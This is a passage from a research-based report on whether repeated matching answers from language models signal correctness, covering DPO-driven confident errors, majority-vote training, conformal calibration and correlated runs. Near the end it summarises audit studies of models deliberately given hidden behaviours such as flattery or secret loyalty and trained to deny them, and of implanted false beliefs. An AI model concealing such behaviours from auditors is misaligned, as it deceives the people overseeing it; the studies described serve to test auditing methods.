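Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common post-training method, explains how this can happen. DPO shows the model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, so training keeps widening it even when the model has never learned the relevant fact. Suppose the model is choosing between only two tokens at temperature 1. If the leading token's score (its logit) is 1 higher than the other's, softmax gives it a probability of 73%. If its score is 4 higher, the probability is 98%.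 Training that widens the gap from 1 to 4 would make almost every run give the same answer, even if the model had learned nothing new about the question.

Huang and colleagues counted these errors at each published training stage of one version of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model made 63 confident errors, and the count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after DPO, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. They also tried limiting how far DPO could widen the gap. After eight passes over the training data, a Mistral model trained with the limit made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 without it. This supports their explanation, although the limit removed only about a third of the errors.

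Over ten new samples at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of the confident errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. The correct answer appeared in only about 7% and 6% of samples, respectively. At temperature 1, persistence fell to 44% and just under 50%, but the correct answer still appeared in only 11% to 12% of samples. The higher temperature mostly replaced one wrong answer with several others, though an auditor would at least see from the disagreement that something was wrong.

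Agreement barely separated confident errors from equally confident correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. As with self-consistent errors, much of this is due to how the researchers selected the answers, since answers with very high token probabilities usually repeat whether or not they are right. Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. The 0.51 does not apply to errors in general, because semantic entropy worked well on the inconsistent errors of the post-trained models that Tan and colleagues tested.

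Post-training doesn't always ruin calibration either. OpenAI's o1-preview had extensive post-training, and its accuracy on SimpleQA still roughly matched how often it gave the same answer. The effect probably depends on the training method and the questions. The models that Huang and colleagues tested also had at most about 15 billion parameters.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. Each model answered each of 1,171 problems eight times in each mode at a temperature of 0.6. If $n$ of the runs on a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the chance that two of the wrong runs match is

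$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If five runs are wrong and four of them give the same answer, $C$ is $12/20$, or 0.6. This estimates the matching rate that the scatter argument depends on.

In all ten comparisons, across two models and five test sets, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, $C$ rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond, the science test with four options per question, and from 0.14 to 0.26 on AIME, the mathematics competition. The AIME result particularly weakens the scatter argument, because two wrong runs agreed about a quarter of the time, while evenly spread errors would match at a rate of about 0.001.

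Because reasoning also makes a model more accurate, its remaining errors might come from problems that attract a particular wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by comparing only problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers in each mode. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

### Training a model on its own majority answer

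Some developers use agreement as a training signal. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in 2025, a model answers a question many times, and the training program treats the majority answer as correct, so it needs no ground truth. The program rewards the runs that gave that answer, which makes the model more likely to give it again.

Suppose four of ten runs give the same wrong answer, three give the right one and three give various other answers. TTRL rewards the four. After enough training, perhaps nine runs in ten give the wrong answer. Agreement has risen from 0.4 to 0.9, while the share of correct runs has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1 or less. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop, in which each round of training enlarges the false majority that supplies the next round's label. It also found that false majorities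 are much more common on harder questions.

If the four runs had been right, the same training would have raised accuracy from 0.4 to 0.9. TTRL can therefore improve a model whose majority answers are mostly correct, and it often does. Wang and colleagues tested it with five small models on six sets of maths, science and other reasoning questions, and measured accuracy as the average over 32 runs. In their published results, ordinary TTRL raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in 4, and collapsed before the end of training in the other 3. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6.1% to 17.4% on the 2025 AIME problems. Two of the three collapses were also on the 2025 AIME problems, with models that had started below 1%.

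In the worst completed run, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on a set of maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Locking in the model's original majority answers is unlikely to explain such a large fall, so training on some questions probably damaged its answers to others. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should study how this failure develops during training, instead of treating the wrong labels as a fixed flaw.

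Developers can also try to make agreement more informative through training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for correct answers and for repeating answers only when they are right, which requires ground truth during training. An outsider who sees ten matching replies usually doesn't know whether the developer trained the model this way, trained it on its own majority answers, or did neither.

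### Repeated answers and the reasons given for them

An auditor may also want to know whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are the ones that produced it. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested this on 150 medical exam questions with six models. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and its consistency was the share of runs that gave the same answer.

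To measure faithfulness, the researchers asked the model for the five clinical concepts behind its answer. They then asked the question five more times, each time removing the mention of a different concept. Faithfulness is the share of removals that changed the answer. In one example, about a newborn, the answer changed after three of the five removals, for a score of 0.6.

Across the 900 pairs of model and question, consistency and faithfulness had a Spearman correlation of −0.47, and the correlation was negative for all six models. The more often a model repeated an answer, the less that answer tended to depend on the concepts the model cited. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model that always gives the same answer may be using a stable shortcut and adding a plausible explanation afterwards.

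At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. An unstable answer can change on a second query even if nobody removes anything from the question. If a model gives one answer in 70% of runs and another in 30%, two runs will differ 42% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a split of 95% to 5%. Unless the second query avoids random sampling, the less consistent model will therefore seem more faithful by chance. A low score can also mean that the question contains several good clues, so removing any one of them makes no difference.

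Faithfulness also differs from correctness. In this study, correct answers had lower faithfulness than wrong ones (0.21 compared with 0.40). The most consistent model, MedGemma, was also the most accurate (87%), and the least consistent, OpenBioLLM, was the least accurate (55%). The study is therefore a reason not to treat a repeated answer as support for the model's explanation of it, but it is not evidence that repeated answers are more likely to be wrong.

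### How many errors repeat?

Defenders of agreement can accept that some errors repeat but argue that most don't. Farquhar and colleagues already exclude repeated errors from their claims for semantic entropy. The dispute is then over how common repeated errors are. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) points out that earlier work had shown that such errors exist but hadn't measured what share of all errors occurs when agreement is high.

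Published counts allow a rough test, and several support the reply. In Chauhan's data, Llama-3-8B got 205 of 500 TriviaQA questions wrong. The best consistency check flagged 142 of those wrong answers (69%), along with about 58 correct ones. The answers it didn't flag were right 79% of the time, compared with 59% for all answers. The confident errors that Huang and colleagues studied made up only about 5% to 16% of all wrong answers in the post-trained models. Wrong answers with lower token probabilities can also repeat, so that range doesn't cover all repeated errors.

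Althoubi's results also support the reply, even though reasoning made wrong answers match more often. With reasoning on, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other four test sets. The AUROC was slightly higher with reasoning off. Reasoning reduced the share of problems that most runs got wrong from 37% to 14%, so there were fewer wrong majorities to detect.

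Other counts are less favourable. In tests by Arana and colleagues, about 40% of the wrong majority answers were unanimous. On SelfAware's unanswerable questions, most of Llama's answers were made up and stayed the same across runs. The reply therefore seems right for ordinary trivia and maths, at least with small models, but wrong for questions that a model can't answer but answers anyway. The auditor's question about an unpublished date may well be one of these, since the training data may never have stated the answer.

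## The case for using agreement only after testing it on known answers

Studies differ widely on how often an agreed answer is wrong. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, 9.5% of unanimous answers were wrong, while Ding found that 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on a graduate science test were wrong. Some researchers conclude that a given level of agreement does not correspond to a fixed level of accuracy. On this view, an auditor who gets the answer "March 2025" ten times can't judge how reliable it is without also asking the same model similar questions with known answers, in the same way, and counting how often the agreed answers are right.

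### From ranked answers to a reliability level

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure that needs only API access. The procedure starts with a calibration set of questions with known answers. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. A program groups the replies that mean the same thing, ranks the groups by size, and records the rank of the first acceptable answer. If the model answers B seven times and C three times, and C is right, the rank is 2.

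The reliability level estimates how often the most common answer is acceptable. With $n$ calibration questions, of which $n_1$ have an acceptable answer in first place, it is

$$\text{reliability level} = \frac{n_1}{n+1}$$

The extra 1 in the denominator stands for the new question the auditor wants to ask. GPT-4.1's level of 94.6% on GSM8K maths problems means the right answer came first on 474 of 500 calibration questions.

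The table gives Mouzouni's reliability levels as percentages, with lower limits at 95% confidence in parentheses. A dash marks a combination the study didn't test.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 94.6 (92.9) | 96.0 (94.5) | 89.8 (87.5) | 95.4 (93.8) | 93.8 (91.9) |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 83.4 (80.6) | 81.6 (78.7) | 66.5 (63.0) | 66.7 (63.2) | 77.8 (74.7) |
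| TruthfulQA (open questions) | 96.8 (95.3) | – | – | 85.3 (82.4) | 84.8 (81.8) |
| BigBench (film choices) | 75.4 (68.9) | – | – | – | – |
| HumanEval (code) | 69.9 (61.4) | – | – | – | – |

How often a model's most common answer is right depends heavily on the task. GPT-4.1's most common answer is right about 95% of the time on school maths but only 70% of the time on code. Llama 4 Maverick does as well as GPT-4.1 on the maths problems but 17 percentage points worse on MMLU. An auditor who had tested Llama only on maths would badly overestimate its accuracy on general knowledge questions.

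The TruthfulQA figures are less trustworthy than the rest because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers without seeing reference answers. On the other four tasks, where Mouzouni could check the grading, GPT-4.1 marked between 77% and 94% of its own wrong answers as correct. The 96.8% therefore mostly reflects GPT-4.1's tendency to mark its own answers as correct.

### What the guarantee promises

The same ranks also support a formal guarantee, through a method called conformal calibration. The user first chooses a tolerable miss rate $\alpha$, say 10%. The program sorts the $n$ ranks from lowest to highest and reads off the one in place

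$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 500 questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 451. If the 451st rank is $M$, the program returns the $M$ most common answers to each new question. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 had 474 ranks of 1, so $M$ is 1 and the program returns only the most common answer. On MMLU it had only 418 ranks of 1, and $M$ is 2.

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90%, the returned set either contains an acceptable answer or carries a flag warning that the right answer may not be among those sampled. It rests on one assumption, exchangeability. The calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable if shuffling them would make no difference to any probability, as when someone draws them all at random from one pool. The new question's rank is then equally likely to fall in any of the 501 places in the sorted list, so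 it falls within the first 451 with probability 451/501, or just over 90%. (Ties between ranks can only raise this figure.)

This proof holds even if the model is inaccurate or its runs aren't independent. Self-consistent errors don't invalidate it, because they are as common among the calibration questions as among the new ones.

Exchangeability can fail if someone picked the calibration questions for their difficulty, if the developer updated the model after calibration, or if an adversary chose the new questions after seeing the old ones.

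The 90% guarantee is also an average over many questions and possible calibration sets. It doesn't apply to each question individually, and the true rate can fall below 90% if a small calibration set is unrepresentative. By Mouzouni's formula, an auditor with 20 calibration questions can be 95% confident only that the true rate is at most 27 percentage points below the target. With 250 questions, the margin shrinks to 8 points.

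The flag is least informative when the runs agree, which is a more serious problem for the auditor. If $M$ is 2 and all ten runs give B, the program has no second answer to return, so it returns B and the flag. It then flags every unanimous answer, including the correct ones. On MMLU, the flag appeared on 89% of GPT-4.1's test questions. The reliability level doesn't help either, because it counts an answer that came first with four runs out of ten the same as one that all ten runs gave. Someone who wants to know how reliable unanimous answers are has to examine them separately.

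### How many known answers are enough?

To test agreement on known answers, the auditor can count the wrong answers among the unanimous ones and put an upper limit on their true error rate. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this calculation. It counts the errors among calibration answers whose uncertainty falls below a threshold and computes an upper confidence limit on their error rate. It then picks the loosest threshold that keeps this limit below the error rate the user will accept.

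The calculation is easy when there are no errors. Suppose an auditor asks a model questions with known answers until it has given 60 unanimous answers, and all 60 are right. If the true error rate of unanimous answers is $r$, the probability of seeing no errors in 60 is $(1-r)^{60}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $r$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

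The limit is therefore about 5%. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, divides 3 by the number of error-free cases, here 3/60. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Ten error-free answers would give an upper limit of only 26% on the error rate, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300. A single error among the 60 raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%. If the true error rate were the 9.5% that Arana and colleagues found, 60 unanimous answers would all be correct only about once in 400 attempts, so a result with no errors would be good evidence that the model's error rate on these questions is lower than 9.5%.

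The 60 answers must be to 60 different questions, because repeating one question 60 times tests only one piece of knowledge. The auditor should also decide what counts as agreement before looking at the results, or choose the rule on a separate set of questions. Otherwise, the auditor can easily find a rule that happens to exclude the errors in this sample. Limits of this kind tend to be cautious. *LEC* (2025), which proposes a less conservative way to control the error rate among accepted answers, found that the limits exceeded the actual error rate at almost every threshold tested.

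### Withholding answers when runs disagree

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tried this approach in an audit of the language model that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs without a server to check its output. The confidence it reported when asked was about 99%, almost regardless of whether it was right.

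The researchers had the model answer each question five times and withheld the answer if the runs disagreed by more than a threshold they had chosen using separate questions with known answers. When they graded the most common answer, agreement among the five runs had an AUROC of 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on GSM8K. They also compared agreement with signals that require less computation, using the same correctness labels for every signal. Agreement then scored 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.79 on GSM8K, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.53 and 0.52, close to chance.

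On 103 factual questions, withholding answers raised the model's accuracy from 42.7% (44 right, 59 wrong) to 82.8% (24 right, 5 wrong), but the model then answered only 28.2% of the questions. Withholding answers removed most of the errors and nearly half of the correct answers.

Agreement multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 6.4, while unanimity multiplied them by 2.3 in the larger commercial models that Arana and colleagues tested. This fits the earlier finding that consistency checks catch a larger share of a small model's errors, though the two studies used different questions and different rules for agreement.

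Even so, 17% of the answers that passed the check were wrong. That figure is imprecise because only 29 answers passed. The calculation that gave an upper limit of 5% for 60 answers with no errors gives about 33% for 5 errors in 29. A developer could reasonably use this check to reduce errors, but shouldn't tell users that answers that pass are reliable.

Pandey and colleagues also tested 76 questions with a false premise, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model confidently made up answers to 75.0% of them without the check and 2.6% with it. In Chauhan's results, agreement barely helped with unanswerable questions. Part of the improvement in Pandey's test comes from the check withholding most answers of any kind, including 72% of those to ordinary factual questions. The invented answers may also have varied more because the model is small. The difference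 between the two results is a good reason to test each model on this kind of question.

### Checking first whether the model knows the subject

In an exploratory experiment, an engineer checked whether a model knew the subject at all before running it repeatedly. The engineer asked four models for the total playing time in one season for each of eight sports leagues, ranging from the National Football League to a Finnish women's basketball league. Each model answered five times in new conversations, with web search on, and the engineer repeated the whole procedure once. Each model also answered a simpler question, with search off, about the winning score in each league's final. If a model declined to answer the simpler question, the engineer disregarded how stable its main answers were for that league.

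The engineer defined stability as one minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean. Stability explained 94% of the variation in accuracy across 64 combinations of model, league and repetition before the filter, and 99.5% across the 52 that remained after it.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the 640 replies covered only eight leagues and one main question, and the half held out for testing used the same leagues and question. Much of the fit also follows from how accuracy and stability are defined. If four of the five answers are right and one is 30% too low, average accuracy and stability both fall by amounts roughly proportional to the error. The points therefore lie near a straight line whenever most answers are right.

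The filter removed a case in which a model's answers were stable but wrong because it consistently guessed too high a number of games. However, the filter requires only an answer to the simpler question, not a correct one. Gemini 3 Flash always guessed, so the filter never excluded it. An auditor who adapts the filter should require correct answers to the simpler questions, since a model that invents a training date will probably invent answers to those as well.

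### When the real question differs from the known ones

The main objection to all these methods is that a hidden fact may not resemble the questions used for testing. Exchangeability then fails, so the guarantee no longer holds. Mouzouni warns that a level computed on public benchmarks doesn't carry over to another field, and advises users to calibrate on a few hundred labelled questions from their own. An auditor who wants the date of a model's newest training document can't do this, because nobody outside the company has the answers to a few hundred questions of that kind.

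To measure the effect of a change of subject, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated 16 open models on one MMLU subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The returned set was supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell at least slightly below it on more than half. The researchers used the models' token probabilities instead of agreement, but the proof requires exchangeability in either case.

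One remedy gives more weight to calibration questions whose text resembles the new ones, and it brought the results closer to the target. It probably wouldn't help much with hidden facts, because a question about an unpublished training date reads much like any other date question, even though the model may never have learned the answer.

Difficulty matters too. In a test on TriviaQA, *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (2025) found that the returned sets fell short of the target when the new questions were mostly harder than the calibration questions, and exceeded it when they were mostly easier. Questions about hidden facts are likely to be hard, so a reliability level measured on ordinary questions will tend to be too high for them.

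The result can change even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied only the temperature and the quantization (the numerical precision of the stored weights). They fixed one setting for the test and calibrated eight small models under each of twelve settings. On MMLU-Pro, the returned set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched, but 63.9% on average when they didn't. This study also used token probabilities, and the effect varied widely between models and datasets. A provider can change such settings without telling anyone, so an auditor should mix the known questions in with the real one in the same session instead of relying on an earlier calibration.

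Agreement may be more reliable than token probabilities under such changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated an agreement-based confidence score on maths problems in one group of languages and tested it on another. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. That is encouraging for auditors who must switch between kinds of question, although the formal guarantee no longer applies. But a change of language is a fairly mild test, because the model has learned the relevant maths in both cases.

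### Planting known answers

Defenders of calibration reply that auditors can create known answers that resemble the hidden ones. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) shows a simple way to do this for information in a model's input. The researchers placed invented facts in a long text, such as the name of the star in the fictional "Flasb" system, and asked the model about them. Because the facts were invented, a correct answer had to come from the text rather than from training or a guess. The researchers also asked for facts that the text never stated, and they asked every question three times.

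An auditor can use a design like this to measure, rather than assume, the two rates that determine how strongly agreement counts as evidence. The planted facts show how often runs agree when the model has the answer ($a$), and the absent facts show how often they agree when it is inventing one ($c$). Suppose runs agree on the right answer for 36 of 40 planted facts and on an invention for 12 of 40 absent ones. Then $a$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.3, so agreement multiplies the odds that the model has the answer by 3. If the auditor initially put the chance that the model had the hidden fact at 50%, agreement would raise it to 75%.

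Researchers who can train a model have more options. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to keep a secret that the researchers knew, so they could score any attempt to recover it. Others train classifiers on a model's outputs under known system prompts.

The planted items still have to resemble the hidden ones in ways that affect the method's reliability, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is hard to ensure. The study built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and further training against confession made auditing harder still. A method tested only on the easier models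 would therefore seem more reliable than it is.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) compared false facts implanted through a prompt with those implanted through training on synthetic documents. When the researchers encouraged the model to scrutinise its beliefs, its belief in the facts from the prompt weakened more, as measured by classifiers applied to its internal states. A fact planted in a prompt is thus a reasonable stand-in for hidden prompt text, but a poor one for something the model learned in training.

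An auditor trying to find the training date of a finished commercial model can't, as an outsider, add documents to its training data. The closest substitute is probably to ask the same question of other models whose developers have published the date, and count how often the answers their repeated runs agree on are right. The auditor then has to assume that the model under test behaves like those models, which agreement among its own runs can't confirm.

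## Do more runs of the same model add independent evidence?

An auditor who has ten matching answers of "March 2025" can easily ask the same question ninety more times. The new runs are statistically independent of the old ones, but they are drawn from the same probabilities, so most of them will repeat the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

### Repeating one question

*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) uses the standard statistical model of repeated runs. If an LLM gives an answer with probability $p$, and that answer appears in $k$ of $n$ runs, then $k/n$ estimates $p$, and the estimate improves as $n$ grows. If all of 10 runs give the same answer, we can be 95% confident that the LLM gives it at least 74% of the time. With 100 identical answers out of 100, this lower limit rises to 97%.

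*CITE* (2026) offers a test that certifies an answer as the one a model gives most often. Its experiments drew 1,000 samples per problem. In one setting, the test certified the most frequent answer in 72% of trials with a limit of 64 samples and in 78% with a limit of 128. The certificate covers only how often the model gives the answer, so it can be valid even when the answer is wrong.

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) assumes that voters choose independently between a right and a wrong option, and that each is right with the same probability $q$. With more voters, the majority's accuracy rises towards 1 if $q$ is above 1/2 and falls towards 0 if $q$ is below 1/2. Separate runs of a model on a two-option question fit these assumptions well.

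| Chance that one run is right | Majority right, 1 run | Majority right, 11 runs | Majority right, 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The reason is that two runs added to an odd number of earlier ones can change the majority result only if the earlier vote was decided by one vote. In that case, once opposing votes cancel, a single earlier vote remains. The new runs correct a wrong result if that vote was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability $(1-q)q^2$. They overturn a right result with probability $q(1-q)^2$. For $q = 0.4$ these probabilities are 0.096 and 0.144, so each extra pair makes the majority less likely to be right.

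With more than two possible answers, the most likely one will be the most common over enough runs, even if its probability is below 1/2. If the model gives the right month 40% of the time and no wrong month more than 35%, the right month will be the most common answer given enough runs. If it gives one wrong month 40% of the time and the right month 35%, that wrong month will be the most common just as reliably.

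### Many questions and the effective number of runs

Auditors often run a model several times on each of many questions and pool the results. The pooled runs are correlated, even though the runs on any one question are independent. If one run gets a question right, the question is probably easy for the model, so another run on it will probably be right too.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, derives the size of this correlation. Let $q$ now vary from question to question, with mean $m$, and score each run 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of one score is $m(1-m)$. Two runs on the same question are both right with probability $q^2$, so across all questions the covariance of their scores is the mean of $q^2$ minus $m^2$, which is the variance of $q$. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a score gives the correlation:

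$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{m(1-m)}$$

The next step is the variance of the share of correct runs when someone picks a question at random and runs it $N$ times. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds up the $N$ variances and the $N(N-1)$ covariances and divides by $N^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{share correct}) = \frac{m(1-m)}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)r\bigr]$$

Without the correlation, the variance would be $m(1-m)/N$. The $N$ runs therefore average out chance only as well as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number of runs:

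$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Survey statisticians have long used this correction for people sampled in groups. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces it to a 1965 work by Kish and applies it to a panel of different models.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. Then $m$ is 0.6, the variance of $q$ is 0.09 and $r$ is $0.09/0.24$, or 0.375. Ten runs are equivalent to $10/4.375$, or about 2.3, independent runs. A hundred are equivalent to about 2.6, and the limit for any number of runs is $1/r$, or about 2.7. The variance of the share correct over ten runs is 0.105. Of this, 0.09 comes from the choice of question, and more runs can reduce only the remaining 0.015.

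To estimate $r$, an auditor only needs to run the model twice on each of a set of questions with known answers. In this example, with 100 questions, the auditor should expect both runs to be right on about 45, exactly one on 30 and neither on 25. The share of questions that both runs get right estimates the mean of $q^2$, here 0.45, and the share of all runs that are right estimates $m$.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the correlation between repeated judgments in seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether a response to a reasoning question matched the reference answer, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.7. Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses so that the difference between the two groups would not inflate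 it. On a set with equal numbers of both, $r$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated model under the standard prompt, doubling the judgments to 20 would raise the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89.

Ignoring the correlation makes results look more precise than they are. At the median correlation in the study, a standard error that treats ten judgments as independent is about 2.7 times too small. An auditor who asks 50 questions ten times each should therefore calculate uncertainty using a sample size of 50 questions, not 500 replies.

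### Variance is not accuracy

The effective number describes how much the share of correct runs varies, not how accurate the majority is. If the questions in the example have two options, adding runs makes the majority almost always right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the hard half. Overall accuracy falls from 0.60 with one run to 0.54 with 11, and approaches 0.50 as more are added. Three independent runs that are each right 60% of the time produce a right majority 65% of the time, so treating ten runs in the example as 2.3 independent ones would wrongly predict a modest gain.

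Other sets of questions with the same $m$ and $r$ would behave differently. Suppose the model is always right on 30% of questions, never right on 10% and right about half the time on the remaining 60%. Mean accuracy is again 0.6 and $r$ is again 0.375. As more runs are added, majority voting moves accuracy toward 0.9 if the model is right slightly more than half the time on that 60%, and toward 0.3 if it is right slightly less than half the time. Liu proves that these are the two extremes for any set of two-option questions with this mean and correlation.

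A low correlation doesn't show that a model is accurate either. If a model has a 0.4 chance of answering each question correctly, $q$ doesn't vary across questions and the correlation $r$ is zero. Ten runs then count as ten independent runs, but on two-option questions their majority answer is more likely to be wrong than the answer from a single run.

Liu's experiments with yes/no tasks show that voting can change accuracy very little when runs rarely differ. A vote among three runs can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two runs disagree. Two runs of Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 disagreed on about 0.6% of questions in one task, so a three-run vote could change its accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2 changed the effect of a five-run vote from a loss of 0.06 points to a gain of 2.57, but it also lowered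 the accuracy of a single run. Some of the gain from voting at high temperatures therefore comes from removing noise that the temperature added.

Zhang and Martinez simulated a judge that is right 86.5% of the time and varied the correlation between its judgments. With no correlation, a majority of ten judgments was right 99.6% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, this fell to 88.5%, and at 0.9 the majority was no more accurate than a single judgment.

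The evidence from the auditor's matching answers is limited in a similar way. Suppose a model that knows the date always gives it. If the model doesn't know, there is a 40% chance that it repeats the same invented answer in every run, and otherwise it is equally likely to pick any of 20 months in each run. Two invented answers then match with probability $0.4 + 0.6/20$, or 0.43, so one match multiplies the odds that the model knows the date by about 2.3. Ten invented answers all match with a probability of almost exactly 0.4, so ten matching runs multiply the odds by 2.5. Treating the nine matches after the first run as independent evidence would give a factor of about 2,000.

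In this example, the second run exposes most of the invented answers that change from run to run. The other eight runs add little, and they provide no way to tell an invented answer that stays the same from knowledge.

### Voting on hard questions

Condorcet's theorem predicts that majority voting will help on questions a model usually gets right and hurt on questions where it usually makes the same mistake. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested this on the 198 four-option questions of GPQA Diamond by comparing the accuracy of a single run with that of a majority vote of 64. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7.

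Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on some questions were larger than the losses on others. If the right answer appears in 10% of runs and a wrong one in 60%, voting lowers accuracy on that question by 10 percentage points. If the right answer is the most common, at 40%, voting raises accuracy by up to 60 points. The largest loss was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while a few questions gained as much as 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

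The count of harmed questions therefore overstates the harm, since it includes every question on which voting removed a model's small chance of being right. Voting was still mildly useful for someone who needs the best average score. The count matters more to an auditor with one hard question, because it shows how often extra runs reinforce a wrong answer.

In the same study, accuracy varied between questions 25.5 times as much for Qwen, and 17.1 times as much for Llama, as it would if all questions were equally hard. If these ratios equal $1+(N-1)r$ with $N=64$, then $r$ is about 0.39 for Qwen and 0.26 for Llama, and 64 runs are equivalent to only about 2.5 and 3.7 independent runs.

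Bahuguna used agreement among eight answers to decide whether to take a larger vote. The procedure accepted the most common answer if at least 75% of the eight matched it, and otherwise took a vote of 64. It needed about a third fewer runs than always voting with 64, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points. It could hardly have been more accurate, since both methods return the model's most common answer and differ only in how many runs they use to find it.

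Agreement also did not reliably indicate which answers were right. When at least 75% of all Qwen's runs agreed on an answer, that answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama it was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less than the 30.4% for questions with less than 50% agreement. Llama's overall accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its result is weak evidence about capable models. Bahuguna withdrew an earlier explanation of why agreement failed and leaves the reason open.

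*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results that also fit the theorem. In its tests of small Llama and Qwen models, voting among runs of one model raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.8% on GSM8K's school maths and from 61.6% to 68.3% on MMLU, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% on problems from AMC, a harder maths competition.

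Voting can also fail because of a bias unrelated to question difficulty. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, Byerly and Khashabi (2026) found that voting lowered performance on tasks with long inputs. Models relied too heavily on certain parts of the input, and every run had the same tendency.

Voting across repeated runs doesn't affect all newer models alike. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that five votes raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90% but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%. The drop is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the difference between the two models is a reason to measure the effect of voting on each model separately.

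### Errors that recur under different prompts

In Ding's audit of GPT-4.1, each person who collected answers wrote their own prompt, so the audit can show whether confident errors persist when the prompt changes. Ding called an answer confidently wrong if at least 80% of a person's 50 runs agreed while at most 30% were right. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of questions for everyone who asked them, and on 50% for at least one person. Usually only two or three people asked each question, and the answer key may be wrong for some questions. Still, many of these errors are clearly not due to chance in one set of runs.

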